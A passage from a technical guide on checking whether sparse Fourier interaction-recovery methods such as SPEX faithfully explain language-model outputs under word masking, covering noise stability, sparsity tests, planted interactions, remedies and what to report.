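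The ratio can be close to 1 even when recovery fails, because false coefficients also add energy. The earlier regression on 5,000 masks left 0.4 of the variance unexplained, and about 450 false sets passed the cut-off of three standard errors. After a least-squares refit, those false coefficients have a combined energy of about 0.39. Adding the 0.60 from the real terms gives a ratio of 0.99, although the surrogate's R² is only about 0.2.

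Comparing the balance with held-out R² exposes the problem. If the surrogate has the right average,

$$\frac{\sum_{S\in K}\hat F(S)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}-R^2=\frac{2\sum_{S\in K}\hat F(S)\left(\hat F(S)-F(S)\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

where K contains only non-empty sets. The difference is zero when every listed coefficient is exact, and positive when the list contains inflated or false ones. A penalty that shrinks coefficients makes it negative. For example, 60 real coefficients of 0.10 that a LASSO has shrunk to 0.07 have an energy of 0.29, but a surrogate made of them has an R² of 0.55.

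The ratio depends on whether it uses the variance of the tree model or of the network. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* points out that even exact Fourier coefficients of a tree model would give the interactions of the trees, not of the network. If the trees' energy is 60% of the network's variance, a rule that keeps 95% of the trees' energy keeps at most 57% of the network's variance, and some of that may not reflect the network's own interactions. In the attention-head study, the variance of the network's accuracy can be calculated from the masks that Butler and colleagues queried, so computing the balance would need no further queries.

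### Energy by order

An analyst can measure how much energy lies at high orders without finding a single coefficient. The method uses pairs of similar masks:

1. Draw a random mask.
2. Make a second mask by copying each bit with probability ρ and otherwise redrawing it with a coin flip.
3. Query both masks and multiply the outputs.
4. Average the products over many pairs.

Consider what happens to one parity function. For each feature in its set, a copied bit leaves the sign unchanged, and a redrawn bit makes the signs agree only half of the time. The product of the two values therefore averages ρ for each feature, or ρ^|S| for the whole set. Products of different parity functions average zero, so

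$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(m)f(m')\right]=\sum_S\rho^{|S|}F(S)^2$$

This quantity is the noise stability of f. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the noise as a low-pass filter, because it removes high-order energy first. The share of energy that survives is:

| Order | ρ = 0.98 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 25% |
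| 5 | 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.5% | 0% |

About a third of the energy at order 1/(1 − ρ) remains, so ρ = 0.9 is most informative around order ten and ρ = 0.98 around order fifty.

Subtracting the squared mean of f from the average product, then dividing by the variance of f, gives c(ρ), the correlation between the two outputs. Noise in separate queries is independent, so it doesn't bias the average product. But it inflates the measured variance, so the analyst should subtract the noise variance from that before dividing.

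Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, prove a limit on the high-order energy for a given noise stability. Their proof is for Gaussian inputs, but the same steps work for masks. With the average removed, the limit becomes slightly tighter:

$$\text{share at order }T\text{ or above}\ \le\ \frac{\rho-c(\rho)}{\rho-\rho^{T}}$$

Two values of ρ also give a lower limit:

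$$\text{share above order five}\ \ge\ 1+1.16\,c(0.5)-1.76\,c(0.9)$$

The second inequality holds because 1 + 1.16 × 0.5^k − 1.76 × 0.9^k is below zero for every order k from one to five and below one for every higher order. The next table applies both limits to three spectra with 80% of their energy at order one:

| Remaining 20% | c(0.5) | c(0.9) | Share above order five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 0.450 | 0.882 | 0 to 5% |
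| Order 10 | 0.400 | 0.790 | 7% to 21% |
| Order 50 | 0.400 | 0.721 | 19% to 21% |

The ranges assume exact correlations. For roughly Gaussian outputs without noise, the standard error of a correlation from N pairs is about (1 − c²)/√N. With 1,000 pairs at each ρ, the lower limit has a standard error of about 0.04. This sample is large enough to detect the energy at order 50, but not to distinguish the 7% in the second row from zero. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.012. The held-out masks can serve as the first mask of each pair, so each ρ needs only one new query per pair.

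Rare events cause the same trouble here as they do for R², because 1,000 pairs may contain no mask that activates a large AND.

*Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) states the formula for any distribution that masks the features independently, so it also applies when more or less than half the features are masked. To study nearly complete prompts, an analyst can keep each feature with probability 0.9 and use the same probability when redrawing bits. The result describes the spectrum defined for that rate, which can differ from the one for uniform masks.

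### The order and location of the missing energy

The same pairs can show the order of the terms a surrogate gets wrong if we subtract its prediction from each output and correlate the two errors instead of the two outputs. This works because each set then contributes the square of its coefficient error.

Suppose R² is 0.6 and there is no noise. If the errors have a correlation of about 0.8 at ρ = 0.9, most of the missing energy is probably at low orders, since a pair would give 0.81. A regression on all pairs, or more masks, might then recover it. A correlation of 0.35 could come from terms of order ten, which SPEX can't find at its usual settings, or from a mixture of 43% pairs and 57% terms of order fifty. The correlation at ρ = 0.5 can distinguish these cases, because it is about zero for the order-ten terms and 0.11 for the mixture.

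This use of correlated masks is a proposal. Haris and colleagues apply noise stability to language models, but with a different kind of noise. They compared two upper bounds on the energy at orders of about 15 and above, for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma on 256-token inputs. The bound from noise stability was two to ten times tighter than the one from average sensitivity. Their theory expands the model in functions of Gaussian inputs, so these figures don't show how much high-order energy the same models have when an analyst masks words.

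Energy also divides by feature. The influence of feature i is the total energy of all sets that contain it, and Haris and colleagues give the formula

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{f(m)-f(m^{(i)})}{2}\right)^2\right]=\sum_{S\ni i}F(S)^2$$

where m^(i) is the mask m with feature i flipped. In the aliasing example, feature 3 has an influence of 0.09, but the recovered list contains only {1,2} and gives it none. The comparison identifies a feature of the missing interaction, which the energy balance can't do.

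If 200 masks have already been queried, flipping each of 100 features in every mask takes 20,000 new queries and estimates each feature's influence to within about 10%. Noise adds half its variance to each estimate, so the analyst should subtract that amount. Dividing the sum of the influences by the function's variance gives the average order of the terms, weighted by energy.

Haris and colleagues measured a related gradient-based quantity for each input token in three language models. A few tokens dominated, especially the first and last, but every token had some influence. A surrogate that leaves out most of the words in a long review may therefore omit many small effects.

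### Testing whether any short list could work

Even a low-order spectrum can spread its energy over too many coefficients for a short list of them to approximate f well. The energy outside the s largest coefficients measures this error, and equals the squared distance from f to the nearest function with only s terms.

Held-out R² gives an upper bound on this distance. For reviews of 256–511 words, SPEX recovered about 100 coefficients per review with an average R² of 0.76, so on average no more than about 24% of the variance lies outside the best hundred or so terms. A low R² does not show that the distance is large, because the method may have failed to recover a sparse spectrum. Proving that no set of s terms would fit well requires a different kind of test.

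Yaroslavtsev and Zhou (2019), in *Fast Fourier Sparsity Testing*, argue that users should be able to test for sparsity before running sparse Fourier algorithms, which depend on it. They note that a test for exact sparsity would be useless on a noisy spectrum, because nearly every coefficient is non-zero and the test could always return "no". Their algorithm instead estimates how far the spectrum is from being sparse.

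It sorts the coefficients at random into about 2s/ε⁴ bins, where ε sets the accuracy. As in SPEX, all the sets in a bin have parity functions that agree on a group of base masks. But the algorithm measures each bin's energy instead of the sum of its coefficients, so coefficients with opposite signs can't cancel. For a random mask x and a random base mask z, let x ⊕ z be x with the features in z flipped. Then

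$$\text{energy of bin }j=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\chi_j(z)\,f(x)\,f(x\oplus z)\right]$$

where χ_j is the parity function that the sets in bin j share on the base masks. The same pairs of queries serve every bin, with different signs. The algorithm repeats the estimates in several batches, takes the median for each bin, and adds up the s largest medians. With enough bins, most large coefficients are in separate bins, so this sum is close to the energy of the s largest coefficients. The rest of the energy is the squared distance.

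The number of queries is of order s/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't grow with the number of features. For s = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is a million queries before constants, compared with 31,488 for a SPEX run on 100 features. Yaroslavtsev and Zhou's proof bounds the error by 14ε, so guaranteeing an error of 0.1 requires ε of about 0.007, which raises s/ε⁴ to about 38 billion. They did not try to optimise the factor of 14, and a practical version might need far fewer queries.

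A flat spectrum shows why the test needs so many pairs. With a million pairs, each bin's estimate has a standard error of about 0.001. Among two million bins, the 100 largest estimates are each about four standard errors too high by chance. Adding them up would put about 40% of the energy in 100 coefficients that actually hold almost none. Chance therefore makes a dense function look sparse, which is the error the test is meant to catch.

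The error is relative to the mean square of f, which includes its average. If a logit averages 3 and has a variance of 1, its mean square is 10, so a relative error of 0.1 is as large as the whole variance. Subtracting the average first avoids this.

A test that needs far fewer queries may exist. Yaroslavtsev and Zhou prove that any method that fixes its queries in advance needs at least a constant times √s queries to distinguish s-sparse functions from functions at a squared distance of 1/3. They show that with fewer queries, a function with s random Gaussian coefficients gives almost the same distribution of outputs as one with Gaussian coefficients on every set. Chakraborty, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Structure of sparse Boolean functions over Abelian groups, and its application*, prove a √s lower bound that also holds when a method chooses later queries after seeing earlier outputs.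 Yaroslavtsev and Zhou call the gap between √s and s the main open problem of their work.

SPEX data allow a cruder estimate with no new queries. Kang and colleagues read each bin 41 times under different shifts, and the average squared reading approximates the bin's energy. If f has about 100 large coefficients, roughly two thirds of the 256 bins in a group contain none of them, so the median bin contains only tail energy and noise. Multiplying that bin's energy by 256 and then subtracting the noise variance gives an estimate of the energy in the diffuse tail.

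Suppose this method estimates the tail's energy at 0.3 for a function of variance 1, and R² is 0.5. The missing energy is then 0.5, of which about 0.2 is probably in larger coefficients that SPEX missed or misjudged. The estimate is rough because sets with similar signatures can distort a bin's average. It also can't distinguish a tail of a thousand terms from one of a billion, and the method is still only a proposal.

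### Repeating the recovery

Repeating the recovery with new masks tests whether the listed sets depend on the first choice of masks. For SPEX, this means drawing new random base masks. The shifts come from a fixed code, so sets with similar signatures in the first run would also have similar signatures in the second. Shuffling the order of the features before the second run changes which sets have similar signatures.

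Sets that pass the cut-off by chance rarely do so twice. Each of the 450 false sets in the regression example has a 0.27% chance of passing again, so about one would appear in both lists. A real interaction can also be missing from one list, because a coefficient exactly at the cut-off passes only half the time. A set that appears once may therefore be false, or real but small. Re-estimating its coefficient on held-out masks is the better way to judge it.

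The overlap roughly indicates how many interactions both runs missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If each run finds 100 real interactions and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 100 × 100/60, or about 167. The two lists together contain 140, so about 27 are missing from both. This figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes all interactions are equally easy to find. It also excludes interactions the method can never find, such as a parity of ten features in SPEX.

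Counting the sets that two lists share gives a coefficient of 0.5 the same weight as one of 0.02, so the analyst should also report what share of each list's energy belongs to the shared sets. If both that share and R² are low, the spectrum may be too dense for any short list to be stable. The two runs may also share errors, since trees that miss an isolated five-way interaction in one sample will probably miss it in the next.

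When two lists of terms differ, querying the model can show which one fits it better. *The List-Decoding Size of Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (Haviv and Regev, 2015) shows that two different functions with at most k terms each must disagree on at least 1/(2k) of all masks. For two lists of 100 terms, that is 0.5% of masks, so about 600 random masks have a 95% chance of including one where the lists disagree. The result doesn't bound the size of the disagreement, which may be negligible. It is more efficient to compute both surrogates on many masks, which takes no queries, and then query the model where their predictions differ most.

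### Planting a known interaction

A list without fifth-order interactions could mean that the model has none or that the method can't find them. Planting a known interaction helps to distinguish the two. Choose a set S and a size a, and add the corresponding parity term to every recorded output:

$$y'(m)=y(m)+a\,(-1)^{|S\cap m|}$$

The next step is to rerun the recovery on the altered outputs, which takes computing time but no new queries because the masks stay the same. If the method works for this set, the set's coefficient should exceed its value in the original run by *a*.

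Testing one planted term reveals little, so the analyst should plant perhaps 100 sets for each order and coefficient size, one at a time. With 100 sets, the share that the method returns has a standard error of at most five percentage points. For a SPEX run with a tail of 0.3, the earlier calculation puts the smallest detectable coefficient near 0.07, and planting would measure that threshold on the actual spectrum. Some of the planted sets should differ by one feature from sets already on the list, because SPEX is most likely to confuse sets that are this similar.

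Planting each five-feature term both alone and together with terms on its subsets would be a useful test of ProxySPEX. Butler and colleagues made a similar comparison in simulations, but their functions were entirely synthetic and lacked a network's spectral tail and noise.

A parity is the easiest term to plant, but an AND may be closer to what a network computes. Because an AND spreads its weight over many small coefficients, a method that finds parities of size 0.1 may completely miss a five-feature AND with a weight of 1. Planting either kind of term tests only the recovery step, so it can't show whether the replacement for masked words or the choice of value function created interactions that the network wouldn't otherwise have.

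The detection rate also helps interpret a list that isn't empty. If a method finds 40% of planted fifth-order terms of size 0.1, and it lists three confirmed fifth-order terms of about that size, the spectrum probably has seven or eight of them.

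## What to do when recovery fails the checks

The checks usually point to one of a few causes, each needing a different response. Some responses only reanalyse saved outputs, so it makes sense to try those before running new queries.

| What the checks indicate | Response | Cost with 100 features | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many low-order coefficients just too small to detect | More bins, or regression on all low-order sets | Four times the queries to halve the detectable size | No help against a very long tail |
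| A few large coefficients above order five | A larger decoding limit | Up to 62,208 queries | Misses large ANDs |
| High-order terms among neighbouring words | Coarser features | 1,024 queries for ten groups | Loses detail within groups |
| A curved output scale | Logits, or a ranking loss | None if the logits were saved | Removes only the density the curve added |
| A few large AND terms | Adaptive Möbius transform | Roughly 1,700 queries for 50 terms, one after another | Needs exact outputs |
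| Noise | A steadier value function, or more queries | Four times the queries to halve the error | Leaves tail energy in place |
| Energy spread over very many sets | Targeted questions | About 3,000 masks for one coefficient | Produces no list |

### More bins and more masks

In SPEX, raising b by one doubles both the bins and the queries. For 100 features, Kang and colleagues give counts of 1,968, 7,872 and 31,488 queries at b = 4, 6 and 8, so b = 10 would take 125,952. With a diffuse tail of 0.3, going from b = 8 to b = 10 would lower the smallest detectable coefficient from about 0.07 to 0.035.

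Running b = 4 and b = 6 first takes 9,840 queries together, less than a third of the number needed for a run at b = 8. If held-out R² rises clearly from b = 4 to b = 6, more bins will probably help again. A flat R² suggests they may not, but doesn't rule it out, because peeling can fail completely at one size and succeed at the next.

If the missing energy is at order three or below, regression makes better use of the same number of queries. Kang and colleagues suggest refining SPEX to choose between the LASSO and the full algorithm based on the number of features and the maximum order. Their code also includes approximate message passing, which often solves the LASSO much faster than the usual method.

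ProxySPEX has no bins, so the only equivalent step is to use more masks. For n features, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which is 1,329 to 5,315 for 100 features. They borrow this rule from compressed sensing and assume that the number of important coefficients grows in proportion to n. A dense spectrum violates that assumption, so the recommended number of masks may be far too small.

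More masks can also improve prediction without producing an explanation. A surrogate with 5,000 small terms may predict the model's output well, but it has too many terms for anyone to read as a list of interactions.

### Higher orders and coarser features

Kang and colleagues bound the number of shifts by the decoding limit t times the logarithm of the code length. Raising t from 5 to 10 therefore requires at most 80 shifts for 100 features. With three groups of 256 bins, the run uses up to 62,208 queries. Reducing b to 7 halves this maximum to 31,104, about the same as the default run, but raises the smallest detectable coefficient by about 40%.

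Even with a larger t, recovering a set of ten features requires every signature bit to be right. If each of the 80 bits has a 2% chance of being wrong, all of them are right only about one time in five, so the coefficient must be well above the usual threshold. A larger t also can't find an AND of ten features, because each of its 1,024 coefficients is only 1/1,024 of its weight.

Grouping the features works better for ANDs. Suppose an AND term requires ten particular words, five in each of two sentences. If the analyst masks whole sentences, the same term becomes an AND of two features. Its weight stays the same, but its Fourier coefficients grow from 1/1,024 to 1/4 of that weight.

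Parities behave differently when words are grouped into sentences. Under the aliasing formula in the SPEX paper, a parity over a set of words becomes a parity over the sentences that contain an odd number of those words. If ten words are split five and five between two sentences, their parity becomes a parity over both sentences. With a six-four split, both counts are even, so the parity contributes only to the average.

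Grouping features merges their coefficients, so the results apply only to the groups. An interaction between two words in one sentence becomes part of that sentence's effect or of the average. Kang and colleagues describe earlier methods that score paragraphs first and then divide them into sentences or words. An analyst could do the same for interactions by finding the sentences that matter and then masking words only within them. The second run would measure the words' effects with the other sentences intact.

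In one HotpotQA input of 128 sentences, with each sentence treated as a feature, the largest third-order interaction SPEX returned consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. If the features had been words, the same dependence could easily have involved dozens of them.

### Undoing a curved output scale

Switching from probabilities to logits, or from an answer's probability to its log-probability, requires no new queries if the analyst saved the outputs. The analyst should then repeat the checks, since the logit may also have a dense spectrum.

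When the curve is unknown, a ranking loss can fit the surrogate to the order of the outputs and ignore their sizes. Brookes and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i,j:\,y_i>y_j}\log\left(1+e^{-(g(m_i)-g(m_j))}\right)$$

Here y_i is the measured output on mask m_i, and g is the surrogate's score. The loss is small when g orders each pair of masks correctly. Applying a strictly increasing function preserves the order, so it doesn't change the loss.

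In simulations, Brookes and colleagues trained small neural networks on 256 of the 1,024 possible ten-position sequences. They applied exponential, sigmoid and cubic curves to random functions, using 20 strengths per curve and 50 functions per strength. As the curve made the spectrum denser, networks trained with squared error ranked the sequences less accurately. Networks trained with the ranking loss often still ranked them almost perfectly, even when the spectrum was close to its maximum density.

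Brookes and colleagues also compared the losses on 15 tasks with real protein data. The ranking loss had the higher average rank correlation on 14 of them, and the difference on the remaining task was not statistically significant. It also identified a larger share of the top 10% of sequences on 11 tasks, but squared error was significantly better on two. Their statement that the ranking loss never did worse therefore holds only for rank correlation.

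The order of the outputs alone can't always determine an interaction. With two features, the outputs 0, 1, 1, 2 are additive and the outputs 0, 1, 1, 5 contain an AND of weight 3, but the order of the four masks is the same in both cases. More features provide more comparisons to constrain the answer. In one simulation with all 256 outputs of an eight-position function, the fitted network recovered the original function almost exactly, up to a shift and a change of scale. Brookes and colleagues say they have no theory of when this happens.

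Using the loss on masked prompts is therefore a proposal that needs its own held-out test. Ordinary R² doesn't suit this test because the score's scale is arbitrary. The analyst can instead report rank correlation, or fit an increasing function from the score to the output on the training masks and then compute R² on new masks.

### Switching to AND terms

A function with a dense spectrum of parity terms may need only a few AND terms. Qin and colleagues described prompts of about a dozen words with short lists of AND and OR terms, which is one reason to try fitting AND terms. Another reason is a fit that has large errors near the full input despite a high R² on uniform masks.

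Erginbas and colleagues' adaptive algorithms repeatedly split the AND terms into smaller groups. To make the first split, they remove some features from the full input. The new output is the total weight of the terms that use none of the removed features, and the change in output is the total weight of the terms that use at least one of them.

Three versions have proven bounds for s terms of at most d features each. The last two columns show these bounds for s = 50, d = 10 and n = 100, using base-2 logarithms and leaving out the unknown constants.

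| Version | Growth in queries | Growth in rounds | Queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully adaptive | sd log(n/d) | Same as queries | 1,661 | 1,661 |
| Partially adaptive | sd² log n | d² log n | 33,219 | 664 |
| Hybrid | sd log n | d log n + sd | 3,322 | 566 |

A round is a batch of queries that can run at the same time. SPEX needs only one round because it fixes all its masks in advance. The fully adaptive version uses far fewer queries, but it needs each output before it can choose the next mask, so its queries must run one at a time. At 1.7 seconds per query, as in the attention-head study, 1,661 queries would take about 47 minutes.

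When features are redundant, as in an OR, Wendler and colleagues' algorithm uses terms that are active when the mask removes every feature in a set. It needs at most nk − k log₂ k + k queries for k terms and n features, or 4,768 for 50 terms and 100 features. In their auction experiment, this kind of expansion needed half as many terms as the Fourier expansion.

Both methods assume that weights don't cancel. In Wendler and colleagues' example with a tablet, a laptop and a pen, buying nothing has a value of zero, so a search that started there would stop immediately and find no terms. They avoid this by starting with the pen included. Both methods also require exact outputs and a spectrum with no tail, so neither is ready for a language model's logits.

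For some dense functions, even AND terms aren't the natural choice. The bent function from the earlier catalogue has 1,024 equal Fourier coefficients, but it is a single "quadratic phase", a sign that depends on which pairs of features the mask keeps. Briët and Castro-Silva (2025) prove in *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* that about n² log n queries, times a factor that depends on the accuracy, are enough to find a quadratic phase that fits nearly as well as the best one. However, exponentially many quadratic phases may partly fit a function, so they don't give a unique list of interactions.

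### Reducing noise

Changing the value function is often the way to reduce noise with the least extra compute. Scoring the probability of a fixed answer removes the noise from sampling text and avoids the abrupt jump in value created by marking each answer right or wrong.

If noise remains, using more bins is better than repeating the same queries, just as new masks are better than repeated ones in a regression. Four repeats of a SPEX run at b = 6 take 31,488 queries, the same as one run at b = 8. With a tail of 0.3 and a noise variance of 0.2, the interference in each bin has a standard deviation of 0.074 with the repeats and 0.044 with the larger run. Repeats make sense when the analyst has already queried every possible mask.

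Adding questions reduces the noise from a small question set. In the attention-head study, using 480 questions instead of 120 would halve the standard error of accuracy, but running the 5,000 masks would take about nine and a half hours per group of layers instead of two and a half.

### Questions that don't need a sparse spectrum

A dense spectrum makes it hard to search for interactions, but an analyst can still estimate the coefficient of a set named in advance from random masks. If the output lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of masks for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ:

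$$N\ge\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating one coefficient to within ε = 0.05, with a failure probability of at most δ = 0.05, takes 2,951 masks, whether the input has 20 features or 2,000. The same masks can be used for several coefficients, and 5,348 masks are enough to estimate 20 coefficients with a 95% chance that all are within 0.05. The analyst must choose the feature sets before seeing these outputs, because the largest of thousands of estimates may be large only by chance, as in a full search.

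First-order effects are especially easy to estimate because there are only n of them. With 5,000 masks and an output variance of 1, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.014. If the true effects were all zero, the largest of 100 estimates would be around 0.04.

The analyst can also ask whether two parts of a prompt interact at all, such as the instructions and a retrieved document. Redrawing the mask bits of group A and taking half the mean squared change in the output gives E_A, the energy of every set that contains at least one feature from A. Divided by the variance, this is the total-order Sobol' index, which *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) defines as a group's share of the variance, including its interactions with everything else. The energy of all sets that involve both groups is then

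$$E_A+E_B-E_{A\cup B}$$

With 1,000 existing masks, this takes 3,000 new queries. It measures every interaction between the two groups, of any order, without identifying one.

Some questions can be answered without a spectrum, by changing the prompt and measuring accuracy. On the altered trolley puzzle, Kang and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 11.8% accurate across 1,000 evaluations. Removing the irrelevant last sentence, about not having stretched, raised accuracy to 20.8%. This comparison would be just as informative if the model's spectrum were completely dense.

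A full search without a sparsity assumption is also possible, but it takes more work. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm divides all feature sets according to whether they contain the first feature, estimates the energy in each group, and discards any group with too little. It then splits the surviving groups on the second feature, and so on. For functions with outputs of 0 or 1, *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) gives the guarantee that, with high probability, the final list includes every coefficient of size θ or more and none smaller than θ/2.

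*Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) describes a related algorithm that needs on the order of (n/θ²) log(n/(δθ)) queries. With 100 features, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 99,000 queries, ignoring constant factors, and halving θ raises it to about 424,000. The search covers all orders, so an empty list means that there is probably no coefficient of size θ or more, even on a set of fifty features.

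Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, adapted this search to the on-off patterns of hidden units. To avoid unrealistic patterns, they set the output to zero on any pattern that doesn't occur in the data. Sets of units that are indistinguishable on the realistic patterns then get the same coefficient. In their example with five units and four realistic patterns, the output equals the third unit, but eight sets, including the set of all five units, have a coefficient of 1/8. They therefore add a filter that rejects redundant units. Restricting masks to natural-looking prompts should cause the same kind of redundancy.

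With about 20 features or fewer, the simplest solution is to query every mask, which gives coefficients with no aliasing or sampling error. Fifteen features require 32,768 queries, compared with 21,504 for SPEX at b = 8. Twenty require about a million, which takes 17 minutes at a thousand queries a second but almost three weeks at 1.7 seconds each. For a longer input, the analyst can choose 10 or 15 features and keep the rest unmasked. The coefficients are still exact, but they only describe how the chosen features interact when all the others are present.

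### From a failed check to a decision

Suppose SPEX, run at its usual settings on a 100-word prompt with a log-probability as the value function, returns 60 sets of words. The recovered function has an R² of 0.5 on 10,000 held-out masks. Repeating a query with the same mask gives exactly the same value, and an estimate using correlated masks shows that half of the spectral energy is above order five.

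SPEX can rarely return a set of more than five words at these settings, so its surrogate could score at most about 0.5. The surrogate has already captured nearly all the low-order energy, so running b = 10 or fitting a LASSO up to order three would gain almost nothing. If the correlated masks had given a wide range for the share of energy above order five, such as 30% to 55%, a low-order regression would still be worth trying.

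Noise isn't the cause, and the output is already on a logarithmic scale, so two options remain for dealing with the missing half of the energy. A run with t = 10 and b = 7 takes about 31,000 queries and could succeed if a few hundred sets or fewer hold that energy. Grouping the words into 12 sentences needs only 4,096 queries for a complete spectrum, so the analyst should do that first. If a few sentence interactions explain most of the variance, they become the main result. If the sentence spectrum is also dense, the analyst should stop looking for a short list of interactions and ask targeted questions instead.

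The 60 word-level sets may still be useful. Re-estimating their coefficients on the held-out masks gives each one a standard error of √(0.5/10,000), or about 0.007. The analyst can report the coefficients that remain clearly different from zero as average effects under random masks.

When recovery fails the checks, the analyst can't claim that the 60 interactions on the list explain the answer, or that words absent from the list don't interact. The analyst also can't use AND weights or Shapley values calculated from the list, because they depend on coefficients that SPEX couldn't recover. Any claim about the unmasked prompt requires separate queries near that prompt.

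### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge a recovery, whether or not it passed the checks:

- The value function and its scale, such as the log-probability of the original answer.
- The mask distribution, including the chance of keeping each feature and what replaces the removed ones.
- The number of queries used for recovery, testing and any later checks, with the method's settings.
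- Held-out R² for each input, with a confidence interval and the highest value that the noise allows.
- The unexplained energy as a share of the variance, and how much of it lies above the highest order that the method can recover.
- The agreement between repeat runs with new masks, both as a share of the listed sets and as a share of their energy.
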